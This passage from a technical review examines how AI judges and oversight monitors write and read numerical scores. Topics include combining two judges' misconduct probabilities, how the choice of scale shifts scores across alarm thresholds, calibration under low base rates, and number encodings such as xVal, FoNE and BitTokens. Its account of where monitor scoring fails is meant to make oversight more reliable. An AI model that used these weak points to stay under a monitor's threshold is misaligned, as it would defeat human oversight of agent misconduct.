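If the prior probability of misconduct was 0.5, scores of 0.73 and 0.60 combine to 0.80. With the second judge's own estimate of 0.40, the result would have been 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, the second opinion should have cancelled the alarm but instead made it look more certain. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the first judge gives 0.20 and the second would have given 0.73, the same weighting lowers the second judge's score to 0.41, and it fails to escalate a case that it otherwise would have.

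Elahi and colleagues found that the formula overcounts evidence when models have debated first. To correct this, they converted each probability *c* to log-odds, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), added the two, multiplied the sum by a discount and converted the result back to a probability. A discount of 1 treats the judges as independent, while 0.5 is right for a judge that copies the other's score, because it turns two scores of 0.73 back into 0.73. In tests with pairs of small and medium-sized open models, the best discount was usually around 0.65.

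With that discount, the 0.73 and 0.60 in the example combine to 0.71, which is still above the threshold. No discount can recover the correct 0.64, because the software never received the second judge's own estimate of 0.40. It can get that estimate only if the second judge rates the transcript without seeing the first score.

Even then, two judges may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide separately whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If every pair of *k* judges has errors with correlation *φ*, the panel is worth about

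*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes and two judges about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

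## How the choice of scale changes the scores models write

The rating scale, which developers mostly choose for convenience, can introduce errors into a model's scores, and these carry over to any model that reads them. Several experiments in 2026 found that a model's rating of the same text can change with the scale, even after the ratings are converted to a common range. The change is usually small, but it can move many cases across a threshold.

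### Agreement with people on three scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models each rate the same 150 items on three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Raters could give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others.

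The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise).

Item variance comes from real differences between the items, and rater variance comes from some raters scoring everything higher than others do. If a judge always scores items one point higher than people do, its ordinary correlation with their scores is perfect but its ICC is below 1. The ICC is therefore more useful to anyone who applies a fixed threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues also measured the average gap between the models' mean score and the students' mean score.

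| Scale | ICC between students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale came out ahead overall, but not everywhere. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers and on 0–100 for sentence similarity.

The experiment did not test why 0–5 did best, but part of the reason may be that the students changed scales too. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six women's agreement hardly changed. The models' agreement with the men fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, but their agreement with the women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Much of the poorer result on 0–10 could therefore come from how a few students used that scale.

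Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. On the full benchmarks, the models' agreement with their own ratings across the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, whose quality is harder to define.

### The same answers on 13 ranges

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, measured how far a judge's scores move when only the range changes. GPT-5 mini rated the same answers on 13 ranges, which differed in width, step size, starting point, symmetry around zero and end points. The researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100 and compared it with the score on the 0–5 scale. These are the changes in the average score for eight of the ranges on three of the six benchmarks:

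| Range | Maths problems | Open-ended requests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | +0.3 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| 0 to 100 | +1.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 |
| 0 to 1000 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| 3 to 15 | −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.8 |
| −5 to 5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| −5 to 2 | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | −1.1 | −7.5 | −5.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −1.3 | −9.1 | −6.0 |

Narrow ranges did worst. This may be partly because a judge that writes one decimal place has only five possible scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and they are 25 points apart after conversion.

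Individual scores changed more than the averages suggest. Across all the ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points. Some would have changed even on the same scale, because judges don't always repeat their ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time when they rated the same response ten times.

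End points could matter far more than width. In a follow-up that used 0–100 as the reference, a range of 6.0 to 7.0 moved 16.0% of scores by more than 10 points, but a range of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%. On the second range, GPT-5 mini wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of its ratings, as if 7 were the top. The conversion then gives

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.80,

so an answer that would have earned full marks on another scale loses 20 points. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer nearly solved this for maths problems, where the share of scores that moved fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Few developers would choose such a range, but the result suggests that judges prefer familiar round numbers and don't always adjust them to the scale.

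Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the scale changed. Switching between a 0–5 scale and a 0.74–1.48 scale moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A larger model could still be unstable, as 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's scores moved by that much. That model was still fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a judge can rank answers well and yet be unusable with a threshold set on another scale.

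### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

Both studies found that the scale matters more when quality is a matter of judgment, but only the first supports using 0–5. The second, by Kim and colleagues, used 0–5 as its reference and collected no human ratings, so it can't show that 0–5 is more accurate. It also found that switching from 0–5 to 0–10 changed about as many scores as switching to 0–100. Averaged over the six benchmarks, 9.3% of scores moved by more than 10 points with 0–10, and 9.7% did with 0–100.

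In a third experiment, models' ratings were closer to people's on finer scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They converted all ratings to a 1–7 scale and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. The models' ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.44 points per sentence when they used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they used 1–7 or −3 to 3.

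Rounding probably explains part of that difference. The two coarser scales allowed only whole numbers, while an average of several people's ratings might be 4.6. Even a judge that was perfect apart from rounding to whole numbers would miss such averages by about a quarter of a point. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so finer scales didn't have this advantage in their experiment.

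Negative numbers caused a larger problem. On the scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and in the worst case a change of scale shifted a judge's average by 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges took 0 to mean "neutral", although on this scale it means moderate toxicity. Among the other scales, the choice changed toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average. Most judges were close to the human averages whatever the design.

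Judges also look more consistent on shorter scales. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, compared rubrics with 5 to 10 levels for its safety ratings. Three judges gave identical scores to 12 of 30 samples with five levels and to 4 of 30 with ten. But identical scores are more likely when there are fewer to choose from, and the spread of the judges' scores, as a share of the scale, differed much less between the two rubrics (0.073 against 0.088).

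These results give developers a good reason to avoid negative numbers on scales for qualities like risk, which run from none to a lot. They don't establish how many levels a scale should have.

### What a threshold of 0.8 means on each scale

Suppose one monitor rates transcripts from 0 to 5 and another from 0 to 10, and software divides each score by its scale's maximum. A 4 on the first scale and an 8 on the second both become 0.8. Treating them as equal assumes that a judge uses both scales the same way, but rounding alone makes that assumption false.

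Take a perfectly consistent judge that assigns each transcript an exact severity between 0 and 1 and then writes the nearest whole number on its scale. On the 0–5 scale, it writes 4 or more whenever the severity is at least 3.5/5 = 0.70. On the 0–10 scale, it writes 8 or more only when the severity is at least 7.5/10 = 0.75. If the severities of 1,000 transcripts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rule that flags everything at 0.8 or above gives these results:

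| Scale | Lowest severity flagged | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 300 |
| 0–10 | 0.75 | 250 |
| 0–100 | 0.795 | 205 |
| 0–10, with severities 0.041 lower | 0.791 | 209 |

The last row also includes the average drop of 4.1 points that Kim and colleagues found for open-ended requests on the 0–10 scale. The same threshold then flags 91 fewer transcripts from the same set than it does on the 0–5 scale. Real severities would not be spread evenly, so the actual difference depends on how many transcripts lie near the threshold.

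Scales that start at 1 need a different conversion. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, dividing by 10 turns the lowest rating into 0.1 instead of 0. Subtracting the minimum from the score and dividing by the range corrects this, so an 8 becomes (8 − 1)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.78, and a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes 0.75.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate 11,700 real texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature of the scale at a time: the number of points, whether decimals were allowed, or whether it included negative numbers. On average, a change moved the converted score by about 0.10 and put about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale.

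Some of that is also due to rounding, since the shortest whole-number scales had only three possible scores. Detailed rubrics did not make the scores steadier, though more reasoning helped the open models. A developer should therefore set a monitor's threshold using cases with known answers, rated on the scale the monitor will use, and set it again if the scale changes.

### Score labels and the order of the rubric

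The layout of a rubric can change scores even when the scale stays the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models rate responses from 1 to 5, using a rubric that listed the scores from lowest to highest. They then reversed or shuffled the list, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation.

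Reversing the rubric changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and 32–46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Using letter grades changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores and 28–37% of Qwen3-8B's. Most of these changes were small. On the largest benchmark, the GPT-4o scores that changed when the rubric was reversed moved by an average of 1.2 points.

Changing the layout of a scale can improve a judge's scores as well as worsen them. On that benchmark, the reversed rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.567 to 0.584. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore recommend unconventional layouts, such as descending rubrics or letter grades. Their results support this only weakly, because the gains were small and varied by judge. On another benchmark, the reversed rubric lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with reference scores from GPT-4.1 from 0.664 to 0.550. It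 is safer to test a layout on the judge that will use it and then keep it unchanged.

### Do models avoid the highest and lowest scores?

People who rate things often avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called *central tendency*. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found a similar pattern when models scored a medical test in which patients draw a clock. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the rubric and 597 drawings, about 100 at each score.

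GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. It was able to use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0.

Some of this compression is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing worth 0 must be upwards. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on clock drawings, and this difference gives a better idea of how much of the compression is excess.

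The effect of central tendency depends on the threshold. In this test, a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't affect the result, but lowering a 4 or 5 to 3 or below does. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared only 28% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, compared with 81% for GPT-5, and the rest would have been false alarms. If a monitor that rates risk from 1 to 10 rarely gave a 9 or 10, an alarm set at 7 would be unaffected, but the worst cases would be harder to tell apart from the merely bad ones.

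Other judges score quite differently. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its ratings on the 0–5 scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also found that scores bunched near the top, which caused many ties. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, five judges rated conversations on several traits and gave a 4 or 5 at most 9.3% of the time on any trait, while people gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings overall. The same judges used the lowest score more often than people did, so they were harsh rather than cautious. A developer has to check how a particular judge scores by comparing its scores with known answers at each level of the scale.

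### A preference for small digits

Models may also prefer certain digits. In many collections of real numbers, such as populations and prices, small first digits are the most common. According to *Benford's law*, the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text and tested whether models had picked it up.

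To test whether models overuse certain digits, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark from seven kinds of number problem, including multiplication, roots and sequences. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. A model therefore overuses any digit that makes up much more than 10% of its output. Counting digits in answers to ordinary questions would not show overuse, because a model that writes many 1s may simply be right.

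All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits. The pattern was stronger in wrong answers, where the first incorrect digit was usually a small one. This suggests that models default to common digits when they are uncertain.

The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. The models wrote fewer 1s, and between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right. Other answers changed from right to wrong, and overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The preference for 1 therefore seems to cause some errors, though probably not many.

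None of these problems involved judging, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. But larger models also favour certain scores when they act as judges. On Li, Dou and colleagues' five-point scale, GPT-4o favoured 4, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half the responses. This makes the effect of changing a threshold hard to predict. If a monitor often writes 0.75 but hardly ever 0.73 or 0.74, raising the threshold from 0.73 to 0.75 changes almost nothing, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.76 could drop many cases.

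### Are written risk scores calibrated?

Unlike a severity rating, a stated probability can be checked against how often the event happens. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on US census data. The main task was to use ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to estimate the chance that they earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts aren't enough to be certain of the answer, so a good model should often give a middling probability.

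They obtained the probability in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A and B. In the written version, they asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. To measure calibration, they sorted the scores into ten groups and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of people in the group) × |average score − actual frequency|.

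They measured ranking separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen high earner received a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. The two can come apart completely. About 37% of the people were high earners, so a model that gave everyone 0.37 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. These are the results for four models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, written | Ranking, multiple choice | Ranking, written |
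|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The multiple-choice probabilities ranked people well but were often close to 0 or 1, even when the facts left a lot of doubt. Written probabilities were better calibrated in most models trained to follow instructions, but they ranked people slightly less well. Results for models without that training were mixed.

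Later work shows that this advantage does not make written probabilities reliable in general. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' risk scores were often consistently too high or too low but still ranked cases well. A developer with enough cases whose outcomes are known can correct a consistent error. Correction helps less when the scores carry little information. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), models answering science questions mostly chose from a few high confidence values. These values had no correlation with accuracy for models trained to follow instructions, and reasoning models did only slightly better.

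The best results come from a task that gave the models much more information. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Averaging the estimates of five simulated experts gave a calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that current models can write well-calibrated probabilities, but estimating success rates on a benchmark is quite different from judging whether one agent misbehaved.

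Calibration also depends on the cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on test transcripts, half of which contain misconduct, so that 73% of the cases scored 0.73 are real. In everyday use, perhaps only 1% of transcripts contain misconduct. If the monitor still gives a score of 0.73 to the same shares of good and bad transcripts, the odds that such a case is real fall from 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7 to

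2.7 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.027,

which is a probability of just under 3%. A reviewer who took the 0.73 at face value would expect about three real cases in every four alarms at that score, but would find about one in 38.

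## Encoding numbers so that models read them better

A well-calibrated score does little good if the next model misreads it. Developers can make numbers easier to read by reformatting the text, changing how a model turns numbers into vectors, or changing how it learns from numerical mistakes. Reformatting works with any model and takes almost no effort. The other two methods have produced large gains in arithmetic, but mostly in small models trained from scratch, and there is little for them to improve when scores are short.

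### Changing only the text

The simplest remedy is to write every score in one notation with a fixed number of decimal places, so that a model reads 0.70 rather than 0.7, 70% or 7e-1. Small models have trouble with mixed notations, which is fairly direct evidence for using only one. The benefit of fixed decimal places is inferred from tests with whole numbers.

Commas every three digits made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better at adding long numbers, but a score such as 0.73 is too short to need them. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee et al., 2023) reports that researchers who used GPT-3 to forecast time series rescaled their numbers, fixed the precision and separated the digits with spaces, which forced the tokenizer to give each digit its own token. In a model that already uses single-digit tokens, the spaces would only add clutter.

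*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* proposes labelling each group of three digits with its place value. The number 1234567 becomes 1m|234k|567, where *m* stands for millions and *k* for thousands. After the decimal point, zeros fill any incomplete group, and the first group gets a *p*, the second *pp*, and so on. A score of 0.73 ends in 730p and a threshold of 0.7 in 700p, so the model can compare 730 with 700. A developer could add the suffixes as ten separate tokens or create up to 10,000 tokens that each combine a digit group with its suffix.

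The scheme is untested, and anyone using a closed model could only type the suffixes as ordinary text. The model might misread them, because 730p looks like a video resolution and *m* can mean metres. Writing 0.730 and 0.700 lines up the digits just as well without new symbols.

### One vector for every number

An ordinary model looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token. Golkar and colleagues' xVal replaces every number in the text with the same placeholder token, which has one learned vector *v*, and multiplies that vector by the number:

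*e*(*x*) = *x* × *v*.

If *v* were (0.2, −0.5, 0.4), then 0.73 would become (0.146, −0.365, 0.292) and 0.70 would become (0.140, −0.350, 0.280). Real vectors have hundreds of entries but are scaled the same way. xVal places all numbers on one straight line, which preserves their order and relative distances. The vector doesn't represent the digits 7 and 3 separately, so to recover 0.73 exactly, the model has to measure how far along the line the vector reaches.

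A standard step inside language models makes this harder. Before processing a vector, they rescale it to a fixed length, which would make 0.73 × *v* and 0.70 × *v* identical. Golkar and colleagues' model also adds a vector for the number's position in the text, which gives the model something to measure against. In the simple case where the two vectors are perpendicular and *v* is as long as the position vector, the share that remains along *v* after rescaling is

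*x* / √(1 + *x*²).

This gives 0.590 for 0.73 and 0.573 for 0.70, a usable difference. For the same scores out of 100, it gives 0.99991 for 73 and 0.99990 for 70, which a model could hardly tell apart. With xVal, scores should therefore run from 0 to 1. Golkar and colleagues also tried a version with several vectors, each sensitive to a different size of number:

*e*(*x*) = Σ tanh(*x* × 10^*i*) × *v*_*i*.

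Tanh levels off at 1, so each vector distinguishes numbers of roughly one size but not larger ones. Extra vectors tended to improve forecasts on data like the training data but made the model worse at handling values absent from training.

In the test most relevant to oversight, the model had to find a number between −3 and 3 in a small dictionary and reproduce it. With xVal, it came close but could not reproduce the number exactly. Models that used text tokens were exact more often but were sometimes far off. Golkar and colleagues also kept all numbers from 0.3 to 0.5 out of the training data. On those numbers, the text-based models got drastically worse, while xVal's performance dropped less. A monitor with xVal might therefore handle an unfamiliar score sensibly but copy it into its report with a small error.

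xVal has a drawback for judges that write scores, too. It produces a number through a separate output trained to minimise squared error, and the best guess under squared error is the average. A judge torn between 2 and 8 would tend to write 5, even if it thought 5 very unlikely. Golkar and colleagues suspect that this is why xVal did badly at estimating the masses of planets from their orbits, where the data left a lot of uncertainty.

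### A circle for each decimal place

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, also give each number a single token, but they build its vector from the kind of waves that researchers have found inside trained models. For each period *T*, the number *x* becomes a point on a circle:

*φ*(*x*, *T*) = (cos(2π*x*/*T*), sin(2π*x*/*T*)).

The periods are powers of ten. A number with one digit before the decimal point and two after it needs periods of 10, 1 and 0.1, so six entries are enough. A score of 0.73 and a threshold of 0.70 look like this:

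| Period | 0.73 | 0.70 | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.897, 0.443) | (0.905, 0.426) | 1.08° |
| 1 | (−0.125, −0.992) | (−0.309, −0.951) | 10.8° |
| 0.1 | (−0.309, 0.951) | (1, 0) | 108° |

The circle with the smallest period repeats every 0.1, so it shows that 0.73 is 0.03 past the last full tenth. It clearly separates 0.73 from 0.70 but puts 0.63 and 0.73 at the same point. The circle with period 1 separates those two, and the circle with period 10 separates 0.73 from 1.73. Together, the circles preserve both the digits and the size of a number. Size depends on the combination because the only circle that orders all numbers from 0 to 10, the one with period 10, places 0.73 and 0.70 about one degree apart.

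A simpler method stores each digit directly as its own entry in a vector, so 567 becomes (5, 6, 7). When Zhou and colleagues tried this, rescaling made the vectors for numbers such as 888888 and 999999 almost identical. After 100 passes through the training data, the best version of this method reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition, while FoNE did better after six.

Small models trained from scratch with FoNE learned to add six-digit decimals with 99% accuracy from 6,400 examples, while models using ordinary tokens needed 409,600. Models using FoNE also got 98.6% of multiplications right, compared with 81.2% for single-digit tokens and 8.1% for the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, which groups digits in threes. Zhou and colleagues did not add FoNE to an already trained model, which they leave for future work.

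### Nine requirements and a binary code

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, drew up nine requirements for an encoding that fits a whole number into one token. They judged xVal, FoNE and their own method, BitTokens, against them:

| Requirement | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per number | yes | yes | yes |
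| Exactly one encoding per value | yes | yes | yes |
| Reflects order and distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Covers a wide range precisely | no | yes | yes |
| Survives rescaling | only for small numbers | yes | yes |
| Stays accurate in low-precision arithmetic | no | yes | yes |
| Changes smoothly with the value | yes | yes | not strictly |
| Can be decoded despite noise | not assessed | yes | yes |
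| Lets a model learn arithmetic | no | addition but not multiplication | yes |

The last row shows why Kreitner and colleagues wanted a new method. To add two numbers in FoNE, a model only has to add their angles on each circle, with no carrying. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and they argue that a model has to decode the digits, multiply them and encode the result again. This would matter for a monitor that calculates an expected score, because it has to multiply a probability by a payoff.

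BitTokens uses the 64 binary digits, or bits, with which computers normally store decimals:

*x* = (−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 1023).

One bit gives the sign *s*, eleven give the exponent *E*, and 52 give the fraction *f*. Since 0.73 = 1.46 × 2^−1, its sign bit is 0, its exponent is stored as 1022, and its fraction is 0.46. Each bit becomes an entry of 1 or −1 in the number's vector. Kreitner and colleagues also include the bits of 1/*x*, which makes division easier to learn.

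The fraction bits of 0.73 begin 01110101 and those of 0.70 begin 01100110. The signs and exponents match, so the first difference, in the fourth fraction bit, shows that 0.73 is larger. The code preserves the value to at least 15 significant digits, but numbers close in value can have very different bits. The fraction bits of 0.50 are all 0, while those of 0.49 begin 1111, and the exponents also differ. The "yes" for order and distance therefore overstates how clearly the code shows them, at least for distance.

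To compare the methods, Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on ordinary text and six number tasks at once. The numbers had up to about 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

| Task | Three-digit tokens | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest number | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
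| Place a number in the right range | 99.3% | 99.2% | 32.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Add or subtract | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiply | 29.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Divide | 37.9% | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |

Placing a number in a range is the closest of these tasks to applying a threshold. The model answers with a letter, so it has to read the numbers but not write one. With FoNE, the model did this almost perfectly but was much worse at finding the largest number, which it had to write out, so it may have more trouble writing numbers than reading them. A model using ordinary tokens also placed more than 99% of numbers in the right range, so a better encoding has almost no room to improve on this task.

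The poor results for xVal and FoNE are weak evidence about how well they would handle short scores. Kreitner and colleagues had to compress a very wide range of numbers into the narrow range that xVal can handle, and Zhou and colleagues' good multiplication results came from much shorter numbers. BitTokens' lead in arithmetic depended on training with easy problems first. Without that curriculum, its multiplication accuracy, measured by how many leading digits were right, fell from 99% to 39%, below the 48% that single digits achieved under the same conditions. Its range accuracy stayed at 100%.

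BitTokens did worse than ordinary tokens at averaging a list of numbers, which oversight pipelines often need to do. Among models trained only for that task, those using three-digit tokens got about 98% of the leading digits right, and those using BitTokens got 53%. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes a number over several tokens can calculate it in stages, while a model that writes it as a single token has to calculate it all at once.

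All three encodings merge different ways of writing the same value. This helps with 0.7 and 0.70, but it would also turn Python 3.1 and Python 3.10 into the same number, which could confuse a monitor reading a coding agent's transcript. Scientific notation and percentages also remain a problem. The software that finds numbers for BitTokens splits scientific notation, so 7e-2 reaches the model as 7 and −2. A risk of 7% would become the vector for 7 followed by a percent sign, which the model could still overlook.

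### Keeping the digits and adding the value

Dutulescu and colleagues avoid the problem of lost digits by keeping the ordinary tokens. They put an extra marker before each number, and a small network *f* calculates the marker's vector from the value:

marker vector = *f*(*x*).

For a score of 0.73, the model receives the marker and then 0|.|7|3. The network also receives the number's sign and how many digits it has before and after the decimal point. A model could use the marker to estimate the number's size and the digits to check its exact value, and could still distinguish version 3.1 from version 3.10.

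Reading a number this way is straightforward, but when the model writes one, the value doesn't exist yet. The model therefore predicts the marker's vector from its own hidden state. Dutulescu and colleagues trained it with three losses:

total loss = loss with the true vector + loss with the predicted vector + 0.5 × (1 − similarity of the two vectors).

The second term trains the model to write numbers without being given the answer, and the third moves the predicted vector closer to the true one. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

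The experiments used small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 38 number tasks, with numbers of up to seven digits. The better of the two versions with the marker answered 72.4% of questions exactly, compared with 68.7% for the same model without it. Most of the gain came from multiplication and division. When picking the larger of two numbers, the model without the marker already scored 99.4%, and the two versions with it scored 99.4% and 99.6%.

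In Dutulescu and colleagues' results, an older method called NumeroLogic did better than theirs on one- and two-digit numbers, although they write that their method beats the alternatives at every length. NumeroLogic, which states in text how many digits a number has, scored 83.7% on one-digit numbers and 78.0% on two-digit ones, compared with 83.3% and 68.4% for the better marker version at each length. It fell behind only from three digits upwards, so a hint in plain text may work just as well for scores as short as 7 or 73. A developer would still have to test that on an existing model, because the models in the study learned each format from the start.

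### Making near misses cost less than wild ones

Training usually treats every wrong token as equally wrong. Suppose the right digit is 9, and a model gives it a 60% probability. The ordinary loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 whether the model puts the other 40% on 8 or on 2, although an 8 would be a much smaller mistake.

*Number token loss*, which Zausinger and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a penalty for numerical distance. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions. The first takes the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, and squares its distance from the right digit *y*:

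loss = (*y* − Σ *p*_*j* × *j*)².

The second uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to reach the right answer. With one right digit, it is simply

loss = Σ *p*_*j* × |*y* − *j*|.

| Probabilities when the right digit is 9 | Ordinary loss | Squared version | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on 9 and 40% on 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 60% on 9 and 40% on 2 | 0.51 | 7.84 | 2.8 |

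The squared version can fail to penalize a wrong prediction. If the right digit is 5 and the model puts half its probability on 1 and half on 9, the average is 5, so the penalty is 0. The Wasserstein version gives a penalty of 4.

Neither version accounts for place value when each digit is a separate token. The penalty for writing 0.83 instead of 0.73 is the same as for writing 0.74, although the first error is ten times as large. If tokens can hold up to three digits, 73 is a single token and the penalty reflects the whole difference. *DEL* (2026) proposes another loss for digits and discusses earlier ones that also model distance.

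Models may handle place value better if they write a number's sign and power of ten before its digits. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) trains models to use this order. For example, 0.73 could be written as plus, minus, 3, 7, 3, 0, meaning +730 × 10^−3. The model therefore writes the number's rough size first, where a mistake would cause the largest error.

These methods mainly apply to the judge or monitor that writes a score. Number token loss might also improve how a model represents the numbers it reads. The added probe loss did this when researchers fine-tuned small models to compare numbers, but number token loss would need a separate test.

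### What each remedy requires

A developer who uses a closed model through an online service can change the text but not the embeddings or the loss. With an open model, the developer can in principle change all three, but Ni warns that changes that help models trained from scratch often don't carry over to models that have finished their main training. Such a model has already learned to work with its own number tokens, so it would have to learn the new vectors without forgetting its old skills. Earlier attempts to change a trained model's tokenizer made the model worse.

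The table lists what each remedy would require and which of the four jobs in reading a score (recognising the digits, representing the size, comparing and acting) it could plausibly help with:

| Remedy | Training | Closed model | Jobs it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notation and fixed decimal places | none | yes | size, comparison |
| Commas or spaces between digits | none | yes | recognition, mainly in long numbers |
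| Magnitude suffixes | needed for new tokens | only as plain text | size, comparison |
| xVal | tested only from scratch | no | size, rough comparison |
| FoNE | tested only from scratch | no | recognition, size, comparison |
| BitTokens | tested only from scratch | no | recognition, size, comparison |
| Value marker before the digits | tested only from scratch | no | size, perhaps comparison |
| Number token loss | can be added to existing training | no | none directly, but helps to write scores |

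For most pipelines, the method in the first row is the obvious choice. It takes one line of code and addresses the mistakes that short scores are most likely to cause.

### What encoding can't fix

No remedy in the table helps with the fourth job, acting on the score. An encoding changes the input to a model's first layer, but the weight the model gives the number against a persuasive explanation or a message from the user depends on what its later layers have learned.

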